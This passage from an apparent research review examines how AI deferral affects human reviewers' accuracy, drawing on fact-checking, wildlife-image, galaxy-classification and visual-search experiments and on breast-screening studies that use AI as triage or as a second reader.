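The design leaves some doubt about whether the message caused the extra omissions. No group had predictions withheld without being told, so the effect of the message can't be separated from the effect of seeing the model's other predictions. The cases without AI also always came first, and clinicians may have become less thorough as they went on. Still, the kind of error changed while overall accuracy stayed close to normal, and missing a pneumonia can be much more serious than giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. A hospital that tests such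 a system should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### Reviewers' effort and the value of automation

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in two stages. In the first, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the model's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, hardly more than the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the model. But when the model's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

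People responded too little to the model when it was confident. The researchers attribute this mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Using a statistical model of how people combined their own information with the AI's, the researchers estimated that eliminating this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while eliminating people's tendency to discount the AI's estimate would raise it by only 0.1. They note that an earlier experiment with professional radiologists found the reverse, so the cause may depend on who the reviewers are.

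Participants also put in less effort when the model seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the model's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Even so, seeing the estimates made people's private judgement only 0.1 points less accurate on average, although the loss was 2.7 points for statements that the model rated below 25%. For estimates between 25% and 75%, which include nearly everything that a confidence-based rule would defer, people spent only about a second less per statement.

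In the second stage, new participants each judged statements under several arrangements. The accuracies below cover all statements, including any the model decided by itself.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimates | 72.3% |
| Model | 73.3% |
| Model when confident, people otherwise, without the estimates | 74.7% |
| Model when confident, people otherwise, with the estimates | 74.9% |

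The best arrangement automated the decision on a statement when the model's estimate was below 33% or above 69% and gave people the rest. It was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the model's help, and it cut the time they spent by 55%. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than using the model alone, so people improved accuracy on the uncertain statements.

When people worked without the estimates, the system automated slightly more, and people spent about a third as long in total as when they judged every statement unaided. If uncertain statements took as long as others, people judged about a third of all statements. The 1.4-point improvement over the model alone would then mean that review raised accuracy by roughly four points on the statements people judged. Reviewers were right on about 64% of these, so the model would have been right on about 60%.

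These estimates depend on the model being well calibrated. If it were right only 70% of the time when it was 90% confident, letting it judge those statements alone would be much less attractive. The participants were amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement, and professional fact-checkers might add more. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one would probably leave fewer uncertain statements for people to judge.

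### Whether to show the model's prediction

The wildlife experiment and Agarwal and colleagues' results seem to conflict on whether reviewers should see the model's prediction, but differences in how useful the predictions were largely explain this. In the wildlife experiment, participants scored 57.8% when they could see the prediction and 60.2% when they could not. In Agarwal and colleagues' best arrangement, people saw the model's estimate for every statement they judged.

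In the balanced wildlife sample, the model's prediction carried no information by itself, because 20 of the 40 pictures predicted to contain an animal did contain one, and so did 20 of the 40 predicted to be empty. The prediction did not help people check their own answers either. The accuracies of 66.3% and 50.5% imply that participants who disagreed with the model were right about 60% of the time, so switching to its answer would usually have been a mistake.

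But people did switch to the model's answer, especially when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures that the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. In both groups of pictures, people changed about one in six of the answers that differed from the model's to match it. The loss was larger than the gain because, before seeing the prediction, people had disagreed with the model on about half of the pictures it got wrong but only about a third of those it got right.

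Participants also had reason to trust the model, because it was right on nine of the ten examples they saw during training. Nobody told them that it would be right on only half of the pictures that followed. Wrong predictions misled participants less when a message about deferral accompanied them. Participants then judged about 50% of those pictures correctly, compared with 41.9% when they saw the prediction alone.

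The 5.1-point gain and 8.7-point loss also give a rough threshold for when showing people the model's prediction would help. If people reacted the same way in other queues, it would help overall once the model was right on more than about 63% of the cases. On the full wildlife queue, where the model was right on 57.7%, showing the prediction would have caused a net loss of less than a point.

The clinician experiment gives a similar figure. Compared with working without AI, seeing the model's predictions improved treatment decisions by 5 points in the group where it was mostly right and worsened them by 12 points in the group where it was mostly wrong. Given these effects, the predictions would help overall if at least about 67% of them were right. The model was right 75% of the time, so showing every prediction should have helped slightly. Weighting the two groups by size confirms this,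 with about 75% of decisions right when all predictions are shown and 73% without AI. Withholding the 28 bad predictions raises the figure to about 77%, but only because the researchers knew which ones to withhold.

In the fact-checking experiment, showing the model's estimates raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when people judged every statement. Much of that benefit came from statements on which the model was confident. When the model decided those statements itself and people judged only the rest, showing its estimates added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The result gives little support for showing predictions on deferred cases, but no reason to hide them.

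How people saw the prediction may also matter. The wildlife participants read only that the model predicted an animal or no animal, even when it had been close to undecided. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability, and an estimate of 55% is obviously little help. They also saw the right answer after each statement, so they could learn how far to trust the estimates. None of the four experiments compared a plain verdict with a probability on the same deferred cases.

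## Experiments on the mix of cases in the queue

A review queue can differ from ordinary work in its mix of classes as well as in its difficulty. If 3% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a certain condition, 15% of the deferred ones might show it. Pesenti and colleagues found evidence that deferral changes the mix in this way, and that a different mix changes people's accuracy even when the images are no harder.

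### Deferral of rare classes

The researchers trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which was present in 3.21% of the training cases. One method, Selective Prediction, is a form of confidence-based deferral. The other two, Compare Confidence and Realizable Surrogate, are forms of learning to defer.

At 90% coverage, a random rule would defer about 10% of the pneumothorax cases. Realizable Surrogate deferred 38.1% of them, Compare Confidence 46% and Selective Prediction 48.3%. This is probably because a model trained on few examples of a class rarely gives that class a high probability. Its scores for real cases fall in the uncertain middle range, while it confidently classifies most of the other X-rays as negative.

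These percentages are shares of all pneumothorax cases, not of the queue. The same measure reached 100% at low coverage, where the system defers nearly every X-ray. Most of the queue must then be X-rays without a pneumothorax.

The prevalence in the queue itself is much lower. If the test cases had the same mix as the training cases, 321 of 10,000 X-rays would show a pneumothorax, and the queue of 1,000 would contain between 122 and 155 of them. The queue's prevalence would then be 12% to 16%, four or five times the rate among all the X-rays. Even if every pneumothorax were deferred, it would be only 32%.

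Pesenti and colleagues also made one class rare by removing some of its training examples, then retrained the system. They did this with galaxy images, tweets, and photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The table shows the class's share of the queue at 90% coverage before and after the removal.

| | Galaxies | Tweets | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Prediction | 53% → 91% | 47% → 92% | 7% → 27% |
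| Compare Confidence | 46% → 67% | 50% → 90% | 7% → 33% |
| Realizable Surrogate | 51% → 90% | 47% → 93% | 6% → 30% |

The researchers made the class rarer only in the training set, so it was still common among the cases the system had to decide. That could happen in practice if, for example, a new kind of scam spread after a company had trained its filter. In the chest X-rays, however, the class is rare in ordinary work too. A queue can therefore be 90% positive only if the class is rare in training but common among the cases to be decided, or if the queue is small enough for a rare class to fill.

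### Galaxies in three mixes

For their experiment with people, Pesenti and colleagues used galaxy images that Realizable Surrogate had deferred. Participants decided whether each galaxy was smooth (fading gradually from the centre) or non-smooth (with visible features such as spiral arms). Of the 226 participants, 72 received a queue that was 90% smooth, 73 a balanced queue and 81 a queue that was 90% non-smooth. The images for all three groups came from the same two pools of 135. The researchers told participants that an AI model had passed these images to a person, but didn't mention the mix.

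| | 90% smooth | Balanced | 90% non-smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |
| Queue accuracy | 65% | 75% | 66% |

The two approximate figures were calculated from the others. In both uneven queues, people were less accurate than the balanced group on the common class and more accurate on the rare class. Both differences on the common class were statistically significant, but on the rare class only the gain for non-smooth galaxies was.

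The researchers' main analysis found a strong interaction between the mix and the class (p < 0.001), meaning that the effect of the mix depended on an image's class. It found no significant main effect of the mix (p = 0.735), despite the ten-point drop in queue accuracy, because the main effect gives both classes equal weight. A simple average of the two class accuracies is 75% in the balanced group, 74% in the mostly smooth group and about 72% in the mostly non-smooth group. Queue accuracy fell further because nine in ten images in an uneven queue belong to the class on which people got worse. A second analysis, which did not separate the classes, found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.007). An organisation needs the queue accuracy to estimate how many of its deferred cases will end up with the wrong answer.

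Part of any such difference comes from the mix itself, because people may find one class easier than the other. If participants had matched the balanced group's accuracy on each class, they would have scored about 73% on the mostly smooth queue and 77% on the mostly non-smooth one. They scored 65% and 66%. These gaps of 8 and 11 points come from a change in how people judged the images.

That change was mostly in their willingness to give each answer. Signal detection theory separates this willingness, called the criterion, from the ability to tell two classes apart, which it measures as

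d′ = z(share of smooth galaxies called smooth) − z(share of non-smooth galaxies called smooth)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The group averages give a d′ of about 1.4 for both the balanced and the mostly smooth queue and 1.2 for the mostly non-smooth one, so people's ability to tell the classes apart changed little. But in both uneven queues, their answers were closer to an even split than the balanced group's accuracy on each class would predict. Participants with the mostly smooth queue answered "smooth" 57% of the time, compared with a predicted 67%, although 90% of their images were smooth. Those with the mostly non-smooth queue answered "non-smooth" about 60% of the time, compared with a predicted 73%.

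As a result, participants scored 25 points below the majority-class baseline on the mostly smooth queue, where answering "smooth" every time would have scored 90%. Only about one in five of the galaxies they called non-smooth really were. As with the mammograms, though, the baseline would have found none of the rare cases.

The experiment separates the effect of the mix from that of difficulty, because the researchers removed every image on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers had agreed. A real queue may have both an uneven mix and hard cases, and the effect of the mix could be larger there, since expectations can influence reviewers more when an image is unclear.

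These lay participants never learned whether their answers were right. Before starting, they had seen six examples of each class, which may have led them to expect equal numbers of each. A professional who has reviewed cases for years would have firmer expectations, which might be quite different.

### The prevalence effect

Research on visual search suggests the opposite errors. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

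Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, set out to separate two decisions people make in a visual search: whether the item they are looking at is a target, and when to stop looking. When targets are rare, people require more evidence before calling something a target, and they stop looking sooner.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a breast screening service. They added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised prevalence from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence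 was 50%.

| | In the clinic, about 1% cancer | In the laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy women | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was significant, unlike the difference in false alarms. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation was, if anything, higher in the clinic, which should have reduced misses there. They could not have run a cleaner comparison, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients in the clinic had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% would require thousands of normal mammograms. Still, radiologists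 who know a set was chosen for a study may look for cancer more eagerly, whatever the prevalence of cancer in the set.

Other experiments strongly support the general effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of items were targets with one in which 40–60% were. On average, low prevalence made people less willing to report a target by 1.8 standard deviations, but it had no significant effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some small studies with weak results were never published, so the true average could be lower. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

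The prevalence effect therefore predicts that reviewers will miss members of the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues found more errors on the common class.

### The test-taker's effect and concept change

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants showed the test-taker's effect, in which people change a correct answer because a long run of identical answers seems unlikely. For example, a student who has answered "B" five times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt the sixth "B", although the earlier answers are no evidence about the sixth question. In a queue of mostly smooth galaxies, this effect would make people call some smooth galaxies non-smooth, so the errors would be in the common class.

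As evidence, the researchers looked at switches, the images on which a participant's answer differed from their previous one. In the uneven queues, each additional identical answer before a switch reduced the odds that the switch was right, by about 8% in the mostly smooth queue and 5% in the mostly non-smooth one. The balanced queue showed no such decline. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

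The same pattern could arise even if people ignored their earlier answers. In the mostly smooth queue, 98% of "smooth" answers were right but only 20% of "non-smooth" answers were. Long runs are usually runs of "smooth", so a switch after a long run is more likely than a switch after a short one to be to "non-smooth", and therefore to be wrong. If each participant answered every image independently at the group's average rates, switches would be right 64% of the time after a single answer, 43% after a run of five and 27% after a run of ten. In the balanced queue, both answers are right about three-quarters of the time, so the length of the run would make almost no difference. The analysis therefore gives little support to the test-taker's effect in particular. A better analysis would compare images of the same class after long and short runs.

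Pesenti and colleagues do not consider a rival explanation, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a category when it becomes rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on checking identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people sorted coloured dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became infrequent, people began to call purplish dots blue. One proposed cause is that people notice how lopsided their answers are and start to doubt their idea of the rare class. Widening the rare category would also produce errors on the common class.

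Feedback seems to largely determine whether people show concept change or the prevalence effect. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. When Ts were rare, the 106 participants who got correct-or-incorrect feedback after each display missed more Ts. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

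In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer made the shift against reporting targets about one standard deviation larger than it was without feedback. Feedback shows people that targets are rare and that "no target" is usually correct, while people who get none may suspect that they are overlooking some targets.

The reversal is less dependable than the prevalence effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the prevalence effect disappeared without feedback, but the reversal was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compared how novices and experts tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became less willing to report cancer cells when the cells were rare and feedback was given, and neither group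 changed significantly without feedback. Clear reversals have come mainly from tasks in which people classify one item at a time. The galaxy task also had people classify one item at a time and gave no feedback, so its results are roughly what one would expect from the research on concept change.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying feedback and the order of the cases. If adding feedback to the galaxy task shifted errors from the common class to the rare one, the lack of feedback would explain why Pesenti and colleagues did not see the prevalence effect. To distinguish the test-taker's effect from concept change, researchers could keep the classes equal overall but show the images in long runs of one class. The test-taker's effect would lead people to wrongly switch to the other class late in a run. Concept change would cause fewer of these errors, provided the runs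 are too short for either class to start to seem rare.

The timing data are inconclusive. Accuracy did not change significantly across the three blocks of 50 images, so fatigue is an unlikely cause. But in a 90% smooth queue, a run of five smooth galaxies is likely within the first few images, so people could have begun to react to such runs long before the first block ended.

### Queues with more positive cases

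The explanations make opposite predictions for a queue that deferral has enriched with true positives. A radiologist might see 3% positives in her ordinary work and 15% in her queue, with cases that are equally hard. If the prevalence effect governs her judgement, she will miss a smaller share of the positives in the queue than in her ordinary work and raise more false alarms. Enrichment would then partly offset the selection effect on missed disease. How much triage enriches real mammogram queues has to be determined from the screening evidence.

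If the test-taker's effect or concept change determines how the radiologist responds, she should give more unnecessary positive verdicts in the 3% workload, because nearly every correct answer there is "clear". In the 15% queue, she would raise fewer false alarms and miss more disease. The clinic results of Evans and colleagues suggest that the prevalence effect is more likely to apply to experienced radiologists, who know that cancer is rare and hear about some of their mistakes.

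A queue that is 90% positive is a greater concern. Moderators could face one if a kind of abuse was rare in the training data but has since become common. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that high prevalence usually makes people more willing to give a positive answer. Moderators would then find most of the violations but wrongly remove some harmless posts. Under either the test-taker's effect or concept change, they would instead start to let real violations through.

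The galaxy results give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose 1,000 deferred posts include 900 violations, and moderators make errors at the same rates as the participants with the mostly smooth queue, with violations in place of smooth galaxies. They would miss 342 violations and wrongly remove 14 harmless posts. With the balanced group's accuracy, they would miss 252 violations and wrongly remove 22 harmless posts. The uneven mix would therefore lead to 82 more errors overall.

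Moderators and other reviewers often work without knowing the right answers, as the participants did. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes this point about security staff, since a human screener would be unnecessary if anyone knew the truth about each case. But reviewers may learn something about the mix of cases from colleagues, appeals or later audits, so their situation lies somewhere between the experiments with feedback and those without.

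### Telling reviewers about the mix

Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the classes in their queue may be uneven. They also suggest deferral methods that account for how people react to the mix, but they tested neither idea.

Telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect should work best against the test-taker's effect, because that effect depends on a mistaken expectation. A reviewer who knows that nine cases in ten are violations has less reason to distrust a long run of them. It is less clear whether a sentence in the instructions is enough. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations about prevalence affect searches differently depending on whether they come from experience or from instructions.

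The remedy could also replace one kind of error with the other. Under signal detection theory, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.4 who knows that 90% of the queue is smooth, and wants as many right answers as possible, should say "non-smooth" only when the evidence is very strong. Queue accuracy would rise from 65% to about 91%, but the share of non-smooth galaxies recognised would fall from 86% to about 19%. If the rare class were cancer, the hospital would be worse off despite the higher accuracy. Reviewers therefore need to know how serious each kind of error is as well as how common each class is.

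Researchers have tested other ways of changing people's expectations, mainly to reduce misses of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People became more willing to report targets, and the change lasted into the next long stretch. An organisation could create similar bursts by inserting cases with known answers, as Evans and colleagues did for measurement. It would have to choose the mix of these cases carefully, because *How one block of trials influences the next* found that a block of rare targets with feedback left people less willing to report targets afterwards.

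*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the prevalence effect as difficult to reduce. Errors on the common class may be easier to correct if they come from reviewers guessing the mix of cases wrong. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same uneven queue, tell only one group the mix, and count the errors on each class separately.

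## Radiology: reader studies, screening records and trials

Breast screening programmes keep unusually good records of what human readers decided and what happened afterwards. In most European programmes, two readers judge each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a panel or a pair of readers arbitrates, deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. The programmes later learn about many of the cancers that everyone missed. Some, called interval cancers, are found between screenings, usually because of symptoms, and others are found at the next screening round.

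Researchers have used three designs to study how AI changes this work. In a retrospective simulation, they run an AI system on old mammograms and combine its answers with the verdicts that radiologists gave at the time. Because radiologists judged every case, the data include human verdicts even on cases the system would have handled without deferring. An ordinary deferral log lacks those verdicts. But the researchers must assume that radiologists would have given the same verdicts if the AI system had been in use. In a reader study, radiologists judge old cases afresh with the AI output in front of them. In a prospective study, the AI system takes part in real screening. This design shows how radiologists behave at work, but missed cancers may take years to appear.

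### Deferral for uncertainty and deferral for risk

An AI system for mammograms usually gives each examination a score for the likelihood of cancer. Under deferral for uncertainty, a form of confidence-based deferral, the system may clear or recall a woman by itself if its prediction seems reliable. Under deferral for risk, the system clears women with low scores, and radiologists read all the other examinations, including those with obvious cancers.

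In 2022, Leibig and colleagues used old mammograms to test deferring uncertain cases to radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the AI system and radiologists together did better than either alone. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its partners presented in 2023, is closer to learning to defer because it also uses clinicians' past decisions.

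Verboom and colleagues (2025) simulated deferral based on uncertainty on 41,469 examinations from the Dutch screening programme. Their model gave a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region in the images. Entropy is highest when a probability is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The researchers chose thresholds for the probability and the uncertainty on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

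The model decided 38% of the examinations without a radiologist. The simulated programme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and its recall rate was also similar, at 23.6 per 1,000 compared with 23.9. Deferral for risk would have saved much less work with this model. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists would have needed to read 91.1% of the examinations to keep detection and recall at their usual levels.

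The two methods also produce queues with very different shares of cancer. The next table compares the Dutch simulation with two sets of records on deferral for risk. The Norwegian figures come from *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a simulation in which the system cleared the half of examinations with the lowest scores. The German figures come from the counts Eisemann and colleagues published for PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women. Radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination, so the table treats those that the AI system did not tag as normal as the queue.

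| | Uncertainty, Netherlands | Risk, Norway | Risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations in the queue | 62% | 50% | 43% |
| Cancers per 1,000 in the queue | 8.6 | about 12 | 14.2 |
| Cancers per 1,000 outside the queue | 9.8 | about 0.2 | 0.2 |

The Norwegian and German figures count only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so the true rates are somewhat higher. Deferral for risk roughly doubled the prevalence of cancer in the queue and left almost no known cancers outside it. Deferral for uncertainty did not raise the prevalence. The difference between 8.6 and 9.8 could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely.

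In Pesenti and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, by contrast, deferring low-confidence cases made a collapsed lung several times more common in the queue. A likely reason for the difference is that the Dutch model was confident about many cancers as well as many healthy women. In the simulation, it made 19% of all recalls without a radiologist.

AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* reports that Verboom and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with AI alone reading only examinations that have a low score and high certainty. Radiologists would then also read the examinations that AI confidently recalls. This may be more acceptable to women, most of whom want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, according to Verboom. It would also raise the prevalence of cancer in the radiologists' queue, and the prevalence effect might then change how they read. The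 Dutch simulation cannot show such a change because it used radiologists' verdicts from ordinary screening.

### Radiologists' accuracy in the two parts

Researchers can measure the selection effect directly by comparing radiologists' original verdicts on the examinations a model would defer with their verdicts on the others. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI model was more uncertain. She described this as some overlap between what is difficult for radiologists and what is difficult for the model.

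The model's area under the curve, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen healthy examination, was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. In the certain group, the model found 85.4% of the cancers and double reading found 88.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. RSNA does not report the radiologists' sensitivity in the uncertain group, so its account does not show how large the drop that Verboom described was. But the model was less sensitive than the radiologists in that group at the same specificity, so their review still improved detection even though they found these cases harder.

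Dense breast tissue probably explains part of the overlap. It was more common among the uncertain examinations, and in the Danish records radiologists found a smaller share of the cancers in very dense breasts. Verboom was surprised to find no difference in the types of cancer.

A confident model can also fail on a hard case. In the Dutch data, a confident prediction would have caused the simulated system to miss only one cancer found at screening, an early cancer that showed up as calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also seen nothing suspicious, but the second wanted to recall her, and arbitration confirmed the recall.

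The German records allow a numerical test of the selection effect for false alarms. The AI software scored every examination but showed its results only to radiologists who used a particular viewer. In the control group, neither reader submitted a report with that viewer. The next table divides this group's examinations by the tag the software gave them. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

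| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 107,164 | 93,915 | 201,079 |
| Women recalled | 1,162 | 6,565 | 7,727 |
| Cancers found | 25 | 1,177 | 1,202 |
| False recalls among women with no cancer found | 1.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 2.2% | 17.9% | 15.6% |

If the software had cleared the women it tagged as normal, radiologists would have read the examinations in the middle column. Their false recall rate on these was 5.8%, compared with 3.3% over all examinations. Their specificity was therefore about 2.5 points below their average, and more than four points below their specificity on the examinations tagged normal. Cancer-free examinations that the software rates as suspicious evidently often look suspicious to radiologists too.

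The positive predictive value of a recall was nevertheless higher for deferred examinations than for all examinations, because cancer was much more common in the deferred ones. A programme that judged its reviewers by predictive value alone would conclude that they did better on the deferred cases.

The control group was not a random sample, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The software tagged 53.3% of the control group as normal, compared with 59.4% of the group read with AI. These differences between the groups might change the exact rates, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference in false recalls between the two columns. The records count only the cancers that screening found, so they cannot show whether radiologists also missed a larger share of the cancers in the queue.

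### Cancers on which AI and readers disagreed

Missed cancers are harder to study because they are rare. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for them in 1,829 examinations that 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies. They selected cancers on which a commercial AI system disagreed with at least one of those readers. After exclusions, 26 cancers remained, of which the AI system had missed 15 and a human reader had missed 11. Fourteen radiologists from nine countries then examined all 26 on an online platform.

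The radiologists rated the cancers that AI had missed as very likely malignant in 19.5% of their readings, compared with 32.5% for those that a human had missed. They also agreed poorly with one another about what they saw. The cancers that AI had missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. A person who takes a second look may therefore still miss a cancer that the AI system overlooked.

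However, the study cannot show how large a selection effect is, because the radiologists rated no ordinary cancers for comparison. With only 26 cases, the difference between the two sets of ratings could also be due to chance. A cancer counted as missed by humans if a single earlier reader had missed it, even if others had caught it.

The AI system scored all 15 of the cancers it missed below 10%, the vendor's threshold for suspicion. Deferral for risk at that threshold would have cleared all of these women without review by a radiologist, so radiologists' ability to recognise the cancers would not have mattered. Deferral for uncertainty could have sent some of them to radiologists, but only if a separate measure had marked the low scores as unreliable.

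### Arbitration with an AI reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the largest reader study of this kind, tested replacing one of the two readers with AI and having people settle the disagreements. It drew on the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, of which 45,602 were usable. It compared the original pair of readers with the original first reader paired with an AI system from Google. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

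In both arrangements, 22 accredited readers worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases that each centre's rules required, 8,732 in total. They saw the current images, any earlier ones and the previous readers' opinions. In the AI arrangement, they also saw boxes around the regions the system had marked. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram.

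The table shows how many women each arrangement would have recalled. Before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader recalled her. The numbers are calculated from the paper's percentages, and those for healthy women are rounded.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
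| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Healthy women (44,879) | 3,900 | 1,600 | 5,300 | 1,400 |

The person and the AI system together flagged 473 of the 723 cancers, 70 more than the two people did. After arbitration, the difference was nine cancers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. Warren and colleagues conclude that reading with AI was not inferior. It did not detect cancers earlier to any notable extent, because the arbitrators dismissed most of the early warnings.

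The arbitrators overruled the AI system's correct recalls of 93 women with cancer. Of these women, 13 had cancers that the original screening found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next round. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the system's 3,124 false recalls. If they had let all 2,400 overruled recalls stand, the programme would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. After arbitration, the ratio was about four to one. Simply telling arbitrators to trust the system more would therefore lead to many more false recalls for each additional cancer found.

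In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), Xi and Golden, who work at Google, which developed the system, describe the 93 decisions as mistakes. That description is too strong for some of the cases. For 84 of the women, the researchers could compare the system's boxes with where the cancer was or later appeared. For 36 of them, the system had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who saw nothing wrong in the marked region judged that region correctly, even though the woman had cancer.

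In 24 other cases, the system's boxes marked only the cancer, and in 20 they marked the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, and the system marked one of them correctly. These 48 cases are better evidence of human error, but some of the cancers may have been too faint to justify a recall at the time, and a recall might not have led to a diagnosis.

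The reference label also affects the comparison between readers. The original pair flagged all 352 cancers from the original screening because, by definition, their readings led the programme to find them. The programme missed the interval and next-round cancers. Arbitrators kept 93% of the flagged cancers from the original screening, but only a quarter of the interval and next-round cancers that the person and AI together flagged. People therefore did much worse on cancers that other people had found hard, whether or not the AI had flagged them.

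Earlier mammograms, which the AI system did not analyse, may have contributed to the errors. They were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arrangement. The researchers suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed a warning because they were reassured to see no apparent change since the last screening. False boxes were also much more common in the overruled cancers, which may have made the correct boxes less convincing.

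Cancer was still rare among the cases the arbitrators saw. Of the 8,732 cases, 584 (6.7%) were positive, about four times the share among all the women. The arbitrators worked outside normal hours and knew that their verdicts would not affect care. Only one had used AI before, and in a survey afterwards most said they "somewhat trusted" the tool. Readers with more experience of its errors might weigh its warnings differently.

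AI also increased the share of cases that went to arbitration. The share rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. It rose less at the other centre, from 11.3% to 13.8%, because that centre already arbitrated every recall. Replacing a reader saved more time than the extra arbitration took. Warren and colleagues estimate savings of 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

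Comparison with a simulation shows why it matters that people made the final decisions in this study. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion simulation using data from five screening services, collected no new human readings and estimated that using AI as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%. With human arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The two studies covered different sets of women, but the simulation could not account for arbitrators rejecting so many correct warnings.

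Both studies used old first readings, and radiologists might read differently if they knew an AI system would be the other reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study of AI as the first reader, warns that simulations may underestimate how many cases will need arbitration. Warren and colleagues' count of arbitrated cases may also be too low, because it depends on the original readings.

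### Trials and screening programmes

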